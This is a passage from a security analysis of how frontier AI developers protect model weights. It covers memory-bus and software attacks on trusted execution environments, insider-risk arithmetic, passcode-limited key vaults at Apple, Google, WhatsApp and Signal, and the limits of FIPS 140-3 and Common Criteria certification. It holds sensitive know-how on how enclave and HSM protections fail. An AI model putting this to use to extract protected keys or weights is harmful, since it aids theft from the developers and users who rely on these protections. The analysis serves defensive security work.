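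The GPU's own protection has had less outside scrutiny. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it a major step forward but also finds that some messages between the host and the GPU do not encrypt the information about where their encrypted contents are. Exposing this information is far less serious than exposing the weights. However, several components are proprietary, so it is harder for outsiders to tell what else might leak.

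### The vendors' reply and the data-centre technician

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but they say an attacker with physical access to the memory bus lies outside the threat model, the published list of attackers that a product is supposed to stop. Intel said this about WireTap and Battering RAM, citing its 2021 description of SGX's limits, and did not plan to register either as a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a related physical attack.

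Drawing the line there is defensible. Customers could read about the limits before they bought the hardware, and large data centres are difficult to enter. *Physical integrity* describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, including armed guards and biometric checks. It argues that attaching an interposer there would involve a chain of people who knew about it, any of whom might talk. A developer that worries about remote hackers but trusts everyone in the building can still benefit a great deal from confidential computing.

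But the developer of a frontier model also has to worry about attackers with physical access. Schneier objects that this is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. KU Leuven, where researchers developed Battering RAM, says an attacker could get access through data-centre maintenance staff, for example, and that the attack leaves no trace. In their threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, possibly through an insider. They also quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which aims to make access by a machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". An attack with $1,000 of equipment is clearly viable when the target is a frontier model and a technician is willing to install the device.

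The risk then depends mostly on the staff. Suppose 200 technicians can open the relevant servers and each independently has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent. If two technicians must be present whenever anyone opens a server, the attacker needs at least two, and the chance that at least two work for the attacker is 1.7 percent. The two would also have to arrange to work together.

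TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's system software, which a technician who replaces memory modules may not have. If an attacker independently had a 5 percent chance of gaining that control, the 18 percent would fall to 0.9 percent. However, the two events are unlikely to be independent, because an intelligence service that has already broken into the servers has a good reason to recruit a technician. An attacker who recruited a cloud provider's employee with both physical and software access would not need to gain control of the software separately.

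Legal compulsion can also avoid the physical barrier. *Physical integrity* notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can prohibit the recipient from telling the customer, though they wouldn't ordinarily concern model weights. The essay suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that a government might combine a cloud provider's cooperation with signing secrets held by the chip maker, and data-centre guards would not prevent this.

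Vendors can also fix some attacks that their threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the small security processor inside its chips. AMD considered the attack out of scope but released mitigations in December 2025. The memory-bus attacks are harder to fix because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, can't replace that encryption. Existing servers will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners retire them.

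### Attacks that need only software

Guards and locked cages don't help against attacks that need no physical access, and the vendors' threat model includes such attacks. Three attacks published or disclosed in 2026 broke AMD's protection through software alone.

The security processor in an AMD chip works like a built-in key-storage module. It sets up the protection for virtual machines and holds the secret behind the chip's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports two flaws that together expose this secret on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. One lets an attacker run their own code on the security processor, and the other lets that code read the secret, a root seed stored in the chip's fuses. The chip derives its attestation signing keys from this seed. Because the fuses can't be rewritten, a firmware update might prevent further thefts but can't replace a stolen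 seed. An attacker with the seed may also be able to sign statements as if the chip were running newer firmware.

*Mior* (2026) shows how an attacker can prevent critical memory protections from being set up without the chip's security processor detecting an error. When the chip starts, the security processor has to set up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. The attack changes the chip's internal routing so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device that the attacker controls. The software that manages the virtual machines can then read and change their memory or forge valid attestation reports.

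*SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache. AMD had already introduced defences against a related family of attacks, but the researchers found gaps in them.

None of these attacks involves guessing a credential, and an attack on an HSM might not require it either. If the HSM's software mishandles a command that it accepts before login, an attacker might take control of the module without entering a PIN. A rule that erases the keys after ten wrong PINs would not stop this attack, because the attacker would not have entered any. A more complicated interface gives an attacker more places to look for such a flaw, however strong the PIN is.

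These discoveries are hard to convert into a yearly probability because nobody knows how many similar flaws attackers have found and kept secret. Even two software flaws a year could leave a developer's platform exposed for half the year, if attackers can exploit each for three months before the developer installs a fix and those periods don't overlap. The developer could reduce this exposure by installing fixes faster and refusing keys to servers with old firmware, but the second measure relies on the attestation being genuine.

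### Checking which machine is asking

The most readily available remedy is for the key service to check which machine is requesting a key, as well as what software it runs. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors or location checks. Intel notes that a platform's owner can identify its machines by their certificates. A frontier developer that owns its servers could record each processor's identity on delivery.

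Developers that rent servers depend on the cloud provider. According to *Physical integrity*, Microsoft's attestations for protected Azure machines include a Microsoft certificate, but Google's attestations for Intel and AMD virtual machines lacked an equivalent signature showing that Google controls the hardware. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Intel has published a standard way for any operator to sign a statement of ownership, but the tools for using it hadn't shipped when the essay appeared.

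A list of approved machines stops an attacker who forges a statement using the key from a privately bought server, but not a technician with access to a listed machine. The list therefore works best alongside controls on who can open a server.

### Protection at the accelerator

Another remedy is to keep the data key from the host processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the key is available only to the accelerator, which decrypts the weights in its own memory. The host passes along encrypted data and needs no TEE, so an interposer on its memory would capture only encrypted weights. If the accelerator also generated the public key for the exchange, a borrowed attestation would be useless, because only the genuine accelerator could decrypt the reply.

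NVIDIA's accelerators have their own signing keys and isolated memory, and encrypted links can join up to eight of them. But the published arrangement still sends the model's decryption key to a virtual machine on the host, so a weakness in the host could expose the weights. Anthropic has asked designers of other accelerators to add a hardware root of trust, a built-in key for proving the chip's identity, so that fewer other components would have to be trusted. When an accelerator has no such support, weights can travel to it unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge is not fully secure.

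Moving the protection to accelerators also makes them a target. If researchers extracted one accelerator's signing key, a key service without a list of approved devices would again be vulnerable to forged statements.

New memory encryption could also help. Intel says an optional integrity check on its newer processors adds protection against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. But an integrity check alone may not detect old data, because that data was valid when the processor wrote it. DDRop therefore calls for a way to verify that data is current. Encrypting the same data differently each time would counter the dictionary that TEE.fail relies on. Chuang and colleagues say providing these guarantees for very large memories needs more research.

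### Tamper response and the secure weight module

A tamper-responsive device detects attempts to open it and erases its keys. Protecting a whole server this way would require sensors around the processors, accelerators and memory modules, so that nobody could insert an interposer unnoticed. Technicians would trigger erasure whenever they replaced a faulty part, but the server would be recoverable because it holds only a temporary copy of the data key, and the key service can release another after an inspection. Erasure would be far more disruptive in an HSM that held the only copy of a key-encryption key.

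The enclosure is useful only if the key service can verify that a server has one. Otherwise, an attacker could extract an attestation key from an ordinary server with the same processor. The enclosure also doesn't protect against software attacks such as Mior, which don't require opening the case.

The most ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, which would protect a whole model the way an HSM protects a key. The developer would load encrypted weights into the module, which would run the model and release only the outputs. An attacker who took over an administrator's account might be able to submit prompts, but the module would have no command for exporting the weights.

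A module that runs a frontier model but has no command to export its weights would be much harder to build than an HSM. Frontier weights are vastly larger than a key, and running them takes many accelerators with fast connections and powerful cooling. A model spread over several modules would also need protected links between them. Developers often improve their inference software, so they would want to update the module, and an attacker who controlled the updates could add an export command. Update approvals would therefore need at least as much protection as the release of a key. Copies outside the module would remain exposed, including those made during training unless training also takes place in protected hardware.

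In 2026 the secure weight module still had to be developed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations. It ranks a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among the priorities for AI security, and confidential computing to protect weights, code and data fourth.

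## Deployed key vaults that limit guesses by their own operators

Nobody has built a secure weight module, but simpler vaults that resist their own administrators have been in use for years. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Signal run vaults that protect customers' backup keys and release a key only to someone who enters the right passcode. The passcode is often a short PIN, which the company's own engineers could find almost immediately if they could guess without limit. These vaults are the closest large-scale precedent for a guess limit that binds insiders, although customer backups differ from frontier models in ways that affect the design.

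### How the vaults work

Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes the vault for the keychain, which stores a customer's passwords. A customer who has lost their devices recovers the keychain as follows:

1. The customer logs in to their iCloud account and responds to a text message sent to their registered phone number.
2. The customer enters a security code. A cryptographic protocol proves to a cluster of HSMs that the code is right without sending it to Apple.
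3. Each HSM in the cluster separately checks that the customer still has attempts left.
4. If a majority of the HSMs agree, the cluster decrypts the customer's escrow record, which contains what a new device needs to unlock the keychain.

After several failed attempts, the customer has to call Apple Support to get more. After the tenth failure, the cluster destroys the record, so support staff can't grant an eleventh attempt.

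Google's vault protects Android backups with the passcode that unlocks the phone's screen. *Google Cloud Key Vault Service* (Walfish, 2018) explains that the phone generates a random recovery key and encrypts it twice, first with a key derived from the passcode and then with the public key of a group of Titan security chips in Google's data centres. To restore a backup, the customer enters the old phone's passcode on the new phone, which sends the chips an encrypted hash of it. If the hash is right, a chip recovers the key and encrypts it for the new phone. If the hash is wrong, the chip counts a failure, and when the count reaches a limit, it stops accepting requests for that customer's key. The limit is ten, according to *Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (Hemmel, Meltzer and colleagues, 2018), an outside audit by the security company NCC Group.

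WhatsApp's design resembles Apple's, with HSMs in five data centres and a majority rule. According to WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), the vault deducts an attempt as soon as a login begins, so an attacker can't avoid the deduction by disconnecting after a wrong guess. Customers can instead bypass the vault and keep their own 64-digit key, which is far too long to guess.

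Signal splits key recovery between three cloud providers. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Signal was then rolling out, with one service on Intel processors at Microsoft, one on AMD processors at Google and one on Amazon's Nitro. The phone needs an answer from all three to recover its key. None of the services can detect whether the PIN was right, so each one counts every request and deletes its part of the secret after u requests.

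Connell and colleagues prove a general bound for this arrangement. If there are n services, each answers at most u requests, and every guess needs answers from t + 1 of them, an attacker has at most

⌊nu/(t + 1)⌋

guesses, where the brackets mean rounding down. The n services can give only nu answers in total, and each guess uses up t + 1 of them. Signal's system has n = 3 and t = 2, so the attacker gets u guesses. If any two services were enough, the system could survive the loss of one, but with u = 10 the attacker would get 15 guesses instead of ten.

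### The chance of guessing a passcode

The table gives an insider's chance of finding one customer's random six-digit code before reaching the limit.

| Vault | Attempts | Chance of success | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | The cluster destroys the record |
| Google | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | The chip rejects further requests |
| WhatsApp | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | The HSMs lock the account permanently |
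| Signal | u | u × 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁵ if u is 10) | Each service deletes its part of the secret |

Codes that people choose themselves are much weaker than the table implies. If one customer in a hundred picks 123456, the insider's chance of guessing a customer's code is at least 1 percent. A phone's passcode is also easy to observe, because its owner enters it in public many times a day.

The attacker may get more than ten guesses at the same passcode. Google keeps a separate vault entry for each device, so a customer who uses one PIN on three devices gives an insider 30 guesses. Replacing the recovery key doesn't reset the failure count, but moving to a new group of chips can. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) says the company, which owns WhatsApp, typically sets up new groups of HSMs no more than once every few years. If a customer kept the same six-digit code through three groups,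 and an insider could make ten guesses at each, the chance of success would still be low, at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but only because Meta rarely replaces the hardware.

### Rolling back the counter

A vault with millions of customers may have to store its failure counts outside the protected chip. Encryption stops an insider from editing a count but not from restoring an old copy. The insider could copy the storage while the count is zero, make nine guesses, restore the copy and repeat. Trying all one million six-digit codes would take about 111,000 restores, or 77 days at one a minute.

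Google and WhatsApp prevent this with a hash tree, a data structure in which one short value at the root depends on every entry. WhatsApp keeps the root inside the HSM, so an old copy of the storage no longer matches it. Google's chip uses a counter that only goes up to detect an outdated tree.

Signal couldn't find an efficient counter of this kind on newer processors, so it keeps all the counts in protected memory and copies them across several servers at each cloud provider. An attacker with physical access might still roll back one server's memory. Suppose a service has seven servers and any four can approve a guess. Two groups of four may have only one server in common, and if the attacker rolls that server back, the second group has no record of the guess that the first group approved. Signal therefore requires five servers out of seven, because any two groups of five share at least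 three servers and rolling back two isn't enough. With this rule, the service can survive only two crashed servers instead of three.

The proof assumes that an attacker can replace memory only in whole pages, which are fairly large blocks. The DDRop attack of 2026 may violate this assumption because it discards selected writes on Intel and AMD servers, but Connell and colleagues outline a defence against rollback of blocks smaller than a page. An attacker who completely defeated the Intel and AMD services would still face Amazon's guess limit.

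Software flaws can also defeat this kind of protection. CyberInsider reports that researchers at the company V12 extracted a private key from the protected memory of another Signal service, which finds users' contacts. The attack required control of the server, which a malicious operator would have. Signal has fixed the flaws.

### Copies, fake vaults and new firmware

An insider who could copy a vault into other modules would get a fresh counter with each copy. With 100,000 copies and ten guesses at each, the insider could try every six-digit code. New HSMs therefore cannot join WhatsApp's group once it is in service. The majority rule prevents a similar attack on the existing modules. If each of five HSMs could answer alone and kept its own count, an attacker who cut the connections between them would have 50 guesses. Because an answer requires three of the five, at most one disconnected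 group can give one.

An insider who stole the vault's private key could test passcodes offline, with no limit on guesses. Making each guess slow to compute helps only a little. At one second per guess, a thousand processors would try all one million codes in 17 minutes. Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* warns that some passwords people choose are too weak for any practical slowdown to protect.

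Splitting a key between servers doesn't by itself stop a company that runs all of them from recovering the key. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025) argues that if X controlled all three of its key servers and none was a hardware security module (HSM), X could probably obtain any user's key.

An insider may find it easier to set up a fake vault than to copy a real one. If the insider can get a phone to accept the wrong public key, the phone will encrypt its secrets for a device with no guess limit. Android phones accept only vault keys that Google has signed with an offline key, which several employees must cooperate to use. WhatsApp builds the vault's public keys into its app. For Messenger, Meta delivers new vault keys over the network, signed by both Meta and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that logs every set of keys it signs.

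An operator could remove the limit by installing new firmware. Apple says it destroyed the administrator cards that permit firmware changes, and that any attempt to change the firmware makes the cluster delete its private key. WhatsApp also destroys its management cards. Google allows updates, but the chip first erases all its stored data, including the group's private key. Signal's servers exchange data only with servers running identical code.

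These rules make it hard to fix bugs. Walfish compares updating a Titan chip to destroying it and installing a new one. If Google needs to make an urgent repair, it has to publish new vault keys and gradually move every customer to them. Signal also moves its customers to a new version of the vault, by having their phones store the secret there while the old version keeps running for about 90 days. All four companies can abandon a vault because most customers still have a working device with a copy of what the vault protects.

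### What the audits found

Hemmel and colleagues spent about four weeks in the summer of 2018 auditing the system, mainly against a malicious Google employee with full administrator access to the servers. They found two critical flaws in the chip's firmware. One let an attacker read the chip's memory, possibly including its secret keys. The other allowed unlimited guesses at a customer's passcode, so an insider who knew about it was certain to find a six-digit code eventually. With the guess limit working as designed, the chance would have been one in 100,000. Google fixed both flaws during the audit.

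Doussot, Lacharité and Schorn (2021) reviewed WhatsApp's vault for NCC Group and reported 23 findings in *End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment*. The most serious included a 512-bit signing key, short enough to break, that would have let an attacker impersonate the vault. WhatsApp had also kept some key material outside the HSMs, which could have let an attacker bypass them. WhatsApp fully fixed 15 of the findings before launch and gave written responses to the rest.

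The audits are good evidence that the companies tried to restrict their own staff, but they can't establish how likely it is that no flaw remains. Hemmel and colleagues checked two cards at one data centre and didn't test physical attacks on the chip. Doussot and colleagues didn't examine the HSM manufacturer's own hardware and software. Neither audit covered a malicious update to the customer's phone or app, which could record the passcode as the customer types it. The evidence that Apple destroyed the cards is its own statement. Meta has promised to publish evidence that it set up each new group of HSMs securely.

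### Wrong guesses as sabotage

A guess limit lets an attacker destroy a key by entering wrong codes. With a limit of ten attempts, this is far easier than guessing a random six-digit code. Apple and Signal reduce this risk by requiring customers to log in before they can guess, and Google imposes increasing delays so that someone who hijacks an account can't use up all the attempts quickly. These measures are less effective against insiders. Doussot and colleagues note that an attacker who took over one of WhatsApp's servers could lock large numbers of accounts, and Connell and colleagues don't try to protect availability from Signal itself.

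For most customers the damage is limited, because they can make a new backup from their phone. A developer that erased the only key to its encrypted weights could lose the model. Servers already running the model would still have the data key in memory and could, in principle, encrypt that key for a new vault. But an attacker could use the same function to send the key to their own vault, so the developer would have to control the function as strictly as any other release of the key.

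A safer design destroys one operator's means of using the key but leaves the key intact. Suppose each of five custodians has a separate vault record, protected by a random six-digit code and a limit of ten attempts. Each record could contain a full copy of the key or one share of it.

| Design | Chance of guessing enough codes | Wrong guesses needed to destroy access |
|---|---|---|
| One record with the whole key | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
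| Five records, each with the whole key | At most 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 |
| Five records, any two needed | At most 10⁻⁹ | 40 |

The bound in the last row is the sum of the chances for the ten possible pairs of custodians, each 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵. It assumes that the attacker cannot bypass several counters at once. An insider who can reach all five vaults can still enter 40 wrong codes, so the developer should put the records under different administrators and keep at least two offline.

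### Delays instead of erasure

A vault can also limit guesses without erasing anything, by doubling the delay after every failure, which is more efficient than a fixed delay. If the delay starts at one minute, an attacker who begins immediately can make 20 guesses in a year, because the first 19 delays add up to 524,287 minutes and a year has 525,600. Against a random six-digit code, the chance of success is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the chance with erasure after ten failures. Over five years, the attacker gets only 22 guesses.

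The attacker can still lock out the real operators for a while, since the delay after 15 failures is more than 11 days. The vault also needs a clock that an insider can't move forward, which a simple count of failures doesn't require.

The developer could shorten such a lockout with a separate recovery key that works only after, say, a seven-day wait. The vault would alert every custodian at the start of the wait, and a quorum could cancel the recovery. If one custodian were enough to cancel it, a single saboteur could block every recovery. Servers already running could keep serving the model during the week, but any that restarted would have to wait for the key.

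Each recovery must give the attacker few new guesses. If a recovery restores ten attempts and the vault permits one a week, an attacker who could trigger every recovery would have about 530 guesses in a year, and a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ of guessing the code. Requiring a new random code after each recovery would barely reduce that chance, but limiting the developer to two recoveries a year would reduce it to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

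### Keys in daily use

Customers rarely recover a backup, whereas a developer needs to decrypt its weights whenever a server loads the model. With 1,000 server starts a day, a Signal-style limit of ten requests, whether correct or not, would delete the key in less than 15 minutes. Servers authenticate by attestation rather than by passcode, so a limit on passcode guesses doesn't apply to them. The vault design is better suited to rare actions that people must approve, such as changing the key-release policy, moving the key to new hardware or recovering it after a failure.

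Insiders also pose a different threat to model weights than to customer backups. An Apple or Google employee who attacks a customer's backup doesn't know the passcode, so the guess limit constrains them. A custodian of model weights can enter their own passcode correctly the first time. The limit still constrains the vault's operators and anyone who steals the vault, but stopping a corrupt custodian requires a quorum of custodians to approve access.

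## Certification: FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria

Google and WhatsApp invited outside auditors to examine their vaults, but most buyers of a hardware security module never see its firmware, so they rely on certification. An independent laboratory checks the manufacturer's claims, and a public authority reviews the laboratory's work. The two schemes that matter most for devices holding weight-decryption keys are FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria. FIPS 140-3 validation shows that a module met a fixed list of requirements, while a Common Criteria evaluation also rates the effort that the easiest known attack would take. Both affect how far a buyer can trust the assumptions behind a bound on attack resistance.

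### From the manufacturer's claim to the certificate

The US and Canadian governments have run FIPS validation together since 1995. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer decides which hardware and software make up the module, claims a FIPS Level for it and hires an accredited laboratory.
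2. The laboratory works through the standard one statement at a time. For each statement, the manufacturer supplies specified evidence and the tester carries out specified checks. Separate tests compare the output of the module's encryption algorithms with known answers.
3. If the module fails a check, the manufacturer corrects it and submits it again.
4. The laboratory sends its report to the government programme. Reviewers reply with comments, which may lead to more testing, until they have no further objections.
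5. NIST publishes a certificate that identifies the module's version and the configuration that the laboratory tested. The manufacturer's security policy appears alongside it.

A buyer sees the final pass but not the failures before it, because a module that needed ten corrections gets the same kind of certificate as one that passed at the first attempt.

The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to be lenient. NIST tries to counter this with penalty points for poor submissions. A laboratory can get five points if a security flaw turns up in a module it submitted. At 12 points within two years, NIST recommends suspending the laboratory's accreditation, so three such flaws in that period would be enough.

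A certificate covers the module, which may be only one part of a product. For example, Thales's Luna T7, an HSM validated at FIPS Level 3 in July 2026, is used in a plug-in card, a network appliance, a cloud service and a key manager, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. The software that controls who can request a key from the module can differ in each, and the module's certificate doesn't cover it.

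### The four FIPS Levels

ISO/IEC 19790, the standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based, covers 11 areas and sets four levels of strictness. The authentication column below comes from Schaffer. The other two columns summarize the standard's requirements for hardware modules.

| FIPS Level | Operator authentication | Physical protection | Extreme temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required | Ordinary production-grade parts | No requirement |
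| 2 | A memorized secret is enough | Visible evidence of tampering | No requirement |
| 3 | A memorized secret, a code from a list or separate device, or a cryptographic key | A strong enclosure, with keys erased if someone opens a cover | The module shuts down or erases its keys, or the laboratory shows that extremes don't compromise it |
| 4 | A cryptographic key that needs a second factor | Keys erased if someone penetrates the enclosure from any direction | The module must shut down or erase its keys, and must also resist deliberately induced faults |

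A FIPS Level 3 module may accept a PIN or password by itself. Buyers who assume that Level 3 requires smartcards could buy a module that a colleague can unlock after watching someone type it. The module's security policy should show which credentials it accepts.

FIPS Level 4 doesn't allow a password alone, but it permits a key stored in software and unlocked with a second factor. Such a key can be stored on an ordinary disk, where malware could copy it and record the password that unlocks it. The highest assurance level in NIST's identity guidelines is stricter and requires a key that can't be exported.

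The FIPS levels also differ in operator authentication, which Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* describes as role-based at Level 2 and identity-based at Level 3. With role-based authentication, a module may verify only that somebody logged in as an administrator. It then can't verify that two approvals came from two people, so a developer would have to enforce a two-person rule elsewhere.

A module's overall FIPS Level is the lowest it achieves across the applicable areas, so two modules with the same overall level can differ a lot in individual areas. Apple, for example, has submitted a key store at FIPS Level 2 overall but FIPS Level 3 for physical security. A developer might reasonably care more about the authentication rating than the physical one if the module is in a locked cage, but both matter if a cloud provider's technicians can reach it.

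The standard covers temperature and voltage because attackers can use them to make a chip misbehave. A brief drop in voltage might cause a processor to skip an instruction. If it skips the one that records a failed PIN, the attacker gets another guess, and repeating this removes the attempt limit. Extreme cold can also make memory hold its contents longer after it loses power.

### Side channels and recent guidance

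FIPS validation is weakest on side channels. ISO/IEC 19790 covers them, but NIST approved no test metrics for them when it set up the scheme in 2020. So a module can reach FIPS Level 3 or 4 without taking the ISO/IEC 17825 leakage test, though its manufacturer can describe its side-channel defences under a separate heading for "other attacks".

NIST changes the detailed rules several times a year, but its change log lists no new side-channel requirement between July 2023 and November 2026. The November 20, 2026 update added guidance on environmental testing. It also explicitly permits, under certain conditions, a standard slow-hashing method for operators' passwords.

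An earlier change, from April 2026, concerns the physical noise that a module uses to generate random keys. From 2027, laboratories must evaluate new noise sources under several operating conditions, which NIST had previously only strongly recommended. This matters because a source that is random at room temperature may be more predictable in the cold. Keys generated in the cold could then have much lower min-entropy than their length suggests, and calculations based on that length would be wrong.

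### The end of FIPS 140-2 and the queue for its successor

FIPS 140-2 certificates have had historical status since September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Federal agencies can keep using modules with these certificates in existing systems, and NIST supports buying more of them for those systems. The rules for agencies don't bind a private AI developer unless a contract or regulation requires it to follow them.

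NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reported more than 1,000 active certificates in April 2026, and NIST listed 771 in early December. The September 21 cutoff probably explains much of the difference. Modules moved to historical status didn't become easier to attack that day, but they are harder to maintain because laboratories can no longer submit updates to FIPS 140-2 modules for validation. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the corrected version needs a new certificate under FIPS 140-3.

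Slow reviews have made that replacement harder. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. Lawlor (2025), the president of a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process on September 24, 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 people. The programme had issued only seven validations in August and September. Lawlor also reported that it hoped to clear its queue by the middle of 2026.

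NIST seems to have come close to clearing its queue of modules waiting for review. Its *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on November 30, 2026, but only 13 of the 172 named modules were still waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had joined the queue since late October, and the other four were storage drives that had waited since 2025. Most of the remaining modules, including HSMs from AWS, Entrust, Thales and IBM, were under review or in the exchange of comments that follows it. NIST issued 39 certificates dated November 2026.

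Some of the earlier speed came from checking less. In 2024, NIST began issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by atsec, another testing laboratory, attributes the shorter life to reduced assurance from a less rigorous review. A buyer who compares two modules by FIPS Level alone could miss this difference in review.

### How certificates age

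A certificate shows which version and configuration of a product was evaluated, not whether the product is secure today, according to *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Masaryk University. The version may already be old when the certificate appears.

For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, calculates a gap of about 19 months between the first release with new quantum-resistant algorithms, in April 2025, and the certificate for them, in November 2026. Companies that build products on OpenSSL then have to package the validated version and test it before customers can use it. Running the validated version on an operating system that the laboratory didn't test puts it outside the tested configuration.

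If a manufacturer discovers that an attacker can reset an HSM's failure counter and releases corrected firmware the next day, customers must choose between certified firmware with the flaw and corrected firmware without a certificate. NIST has a separate route for validating fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities and a lighter process for modest updates, but both take time. A developer who cares mainly about protecting the weights should install the fix, while one whose contract requires validated cryptography may have to wait until the fix is certified.

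The hundreds of certificates do not represent hundreds of independent tests, because some of the certified products share code. Hurst notes that companies can obtain a certificate in their own name for an unchanged copy of the validated OpenSSL module, and NIST lists several products that are openly based on it. An undiscovered flaw in that module could affect every product that uses it. A developer who splits a key between two vendors' products, hoping that they will fail independently, should find out whether both contain the same code.

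### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria evaluators look for attacks more directly than FIPS 140-3 testers do. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists what the product should protect and against whom. An evaluator then searches for vulnerabilities, tests the promising ones and scores each attack by the effort it needs, which is called its attack potential. The general evaluation method calculates this score by adding up points for five factors.

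| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
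| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if a manufacturer shares it with partners under a confidentiality agreement and "critical" if only a few people have it. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and "moderate" if they need less than a month. Attacks that need many samples also score higher.

The total determines which of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, the product can pass. Its easiest practical attack sets the limit.

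| Score of the easiest attack | Product resists attackers with | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rated attack potential | None |
| 10–13 | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose an attacker wants the operator's PIN for an HSM. They buy a second module of the same type and spend almost three months learning to recognize each digit from the module's electromagnetic emissions, which scores 10 points. The work needs an expert (6 points) and a technical manual that the manufacturer gives only to partners (3). The attacker then needs three days near the target module (4), with a probe and a good oscilloscope (4). The total is 27, so the module could still pass AVA_VAN.5 despite this attack.

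The score depends as much on the attacker's circumstances as on the module. The second column of scores below is for a data-centre technician with unlimited access. The third is for an outsider with moderate skill who can repeat the attack within a week because the method and software have been published.

| Factor | Original attack | Technician | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 10 | 1 |
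| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 23 | 12 |
| Highest level possible | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.2 |

The module is identical in all three cases. Evaluators of smartcards and HSMs use specialized versions of the table, which score finding an attack separately from repeating it. This reduces the problem with published attacks, but an evaluator still can't score an attack that nobody has thought of. For example, about 80 evaluations at the top two levels missed the EUCLEAK vulnerability.

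### The HSM profile and the European scheme

A manufacturer that writes its own security target could leave out inconvenient threats. A protection profile reduces this risk by setting common requirements for a type of product. The main European profile for HSMs, EN 419221-5, covers modules used by companies that issue electronic signatures and digital certificates. It requires AVA_VAN.5, the top level of vulnerability analysis.

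The profile also assumes that the module sits in a protected place that only authorized administrators can enter, and that those administrators keep the surrounding equipment secure. These assumptions are reasonable for a company with a locked room and trusted staff, but for model weights they leave out much of the risk from insiders. If an administrator lets an accomplice into the room, the attack falls outside the certificate's conditions, and the AVA_VAN.5 rating may no longer be a good guide to how long the module would resist.

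The European Union has its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" for products at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" for those at AVA_VAN.3 to 5. Buyers also need the AVA_VAN number, because a "high" certificate can mean resistance to enhanced-basic attacks or to much more demanding ones. Certificates normally last up to five years, during which manufacturers must monitor their products for new vulnerabilities. Authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate over a serious flaw, so one still in force is somewhat better evidence of a product's current security than the original evaluation alone.

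### Why a rank isn't a probability

Attack potential ranks attacks by effort, so a buyer can use it to compare products, but the points don't measure effort on a regular scale. An attack with 26 points isn't twice as hard as one with 13, and an attack that takes seven months gets the same 19 points for time as one that takes seven years.

The points also don't show how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. The hypothetical 27-point attack needs one expert for three months and some specialized equipment. If the expert costs $30,000 a month and the equipment $50,000, the attack costs $140,000, or about 0.2 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A thief looking for bank-card PINs might not attempt it, but a state that wants the weights probably would. If the attack is reliable, the state's chance of success could be close to 1 even though the module resists "high" attack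 potential.

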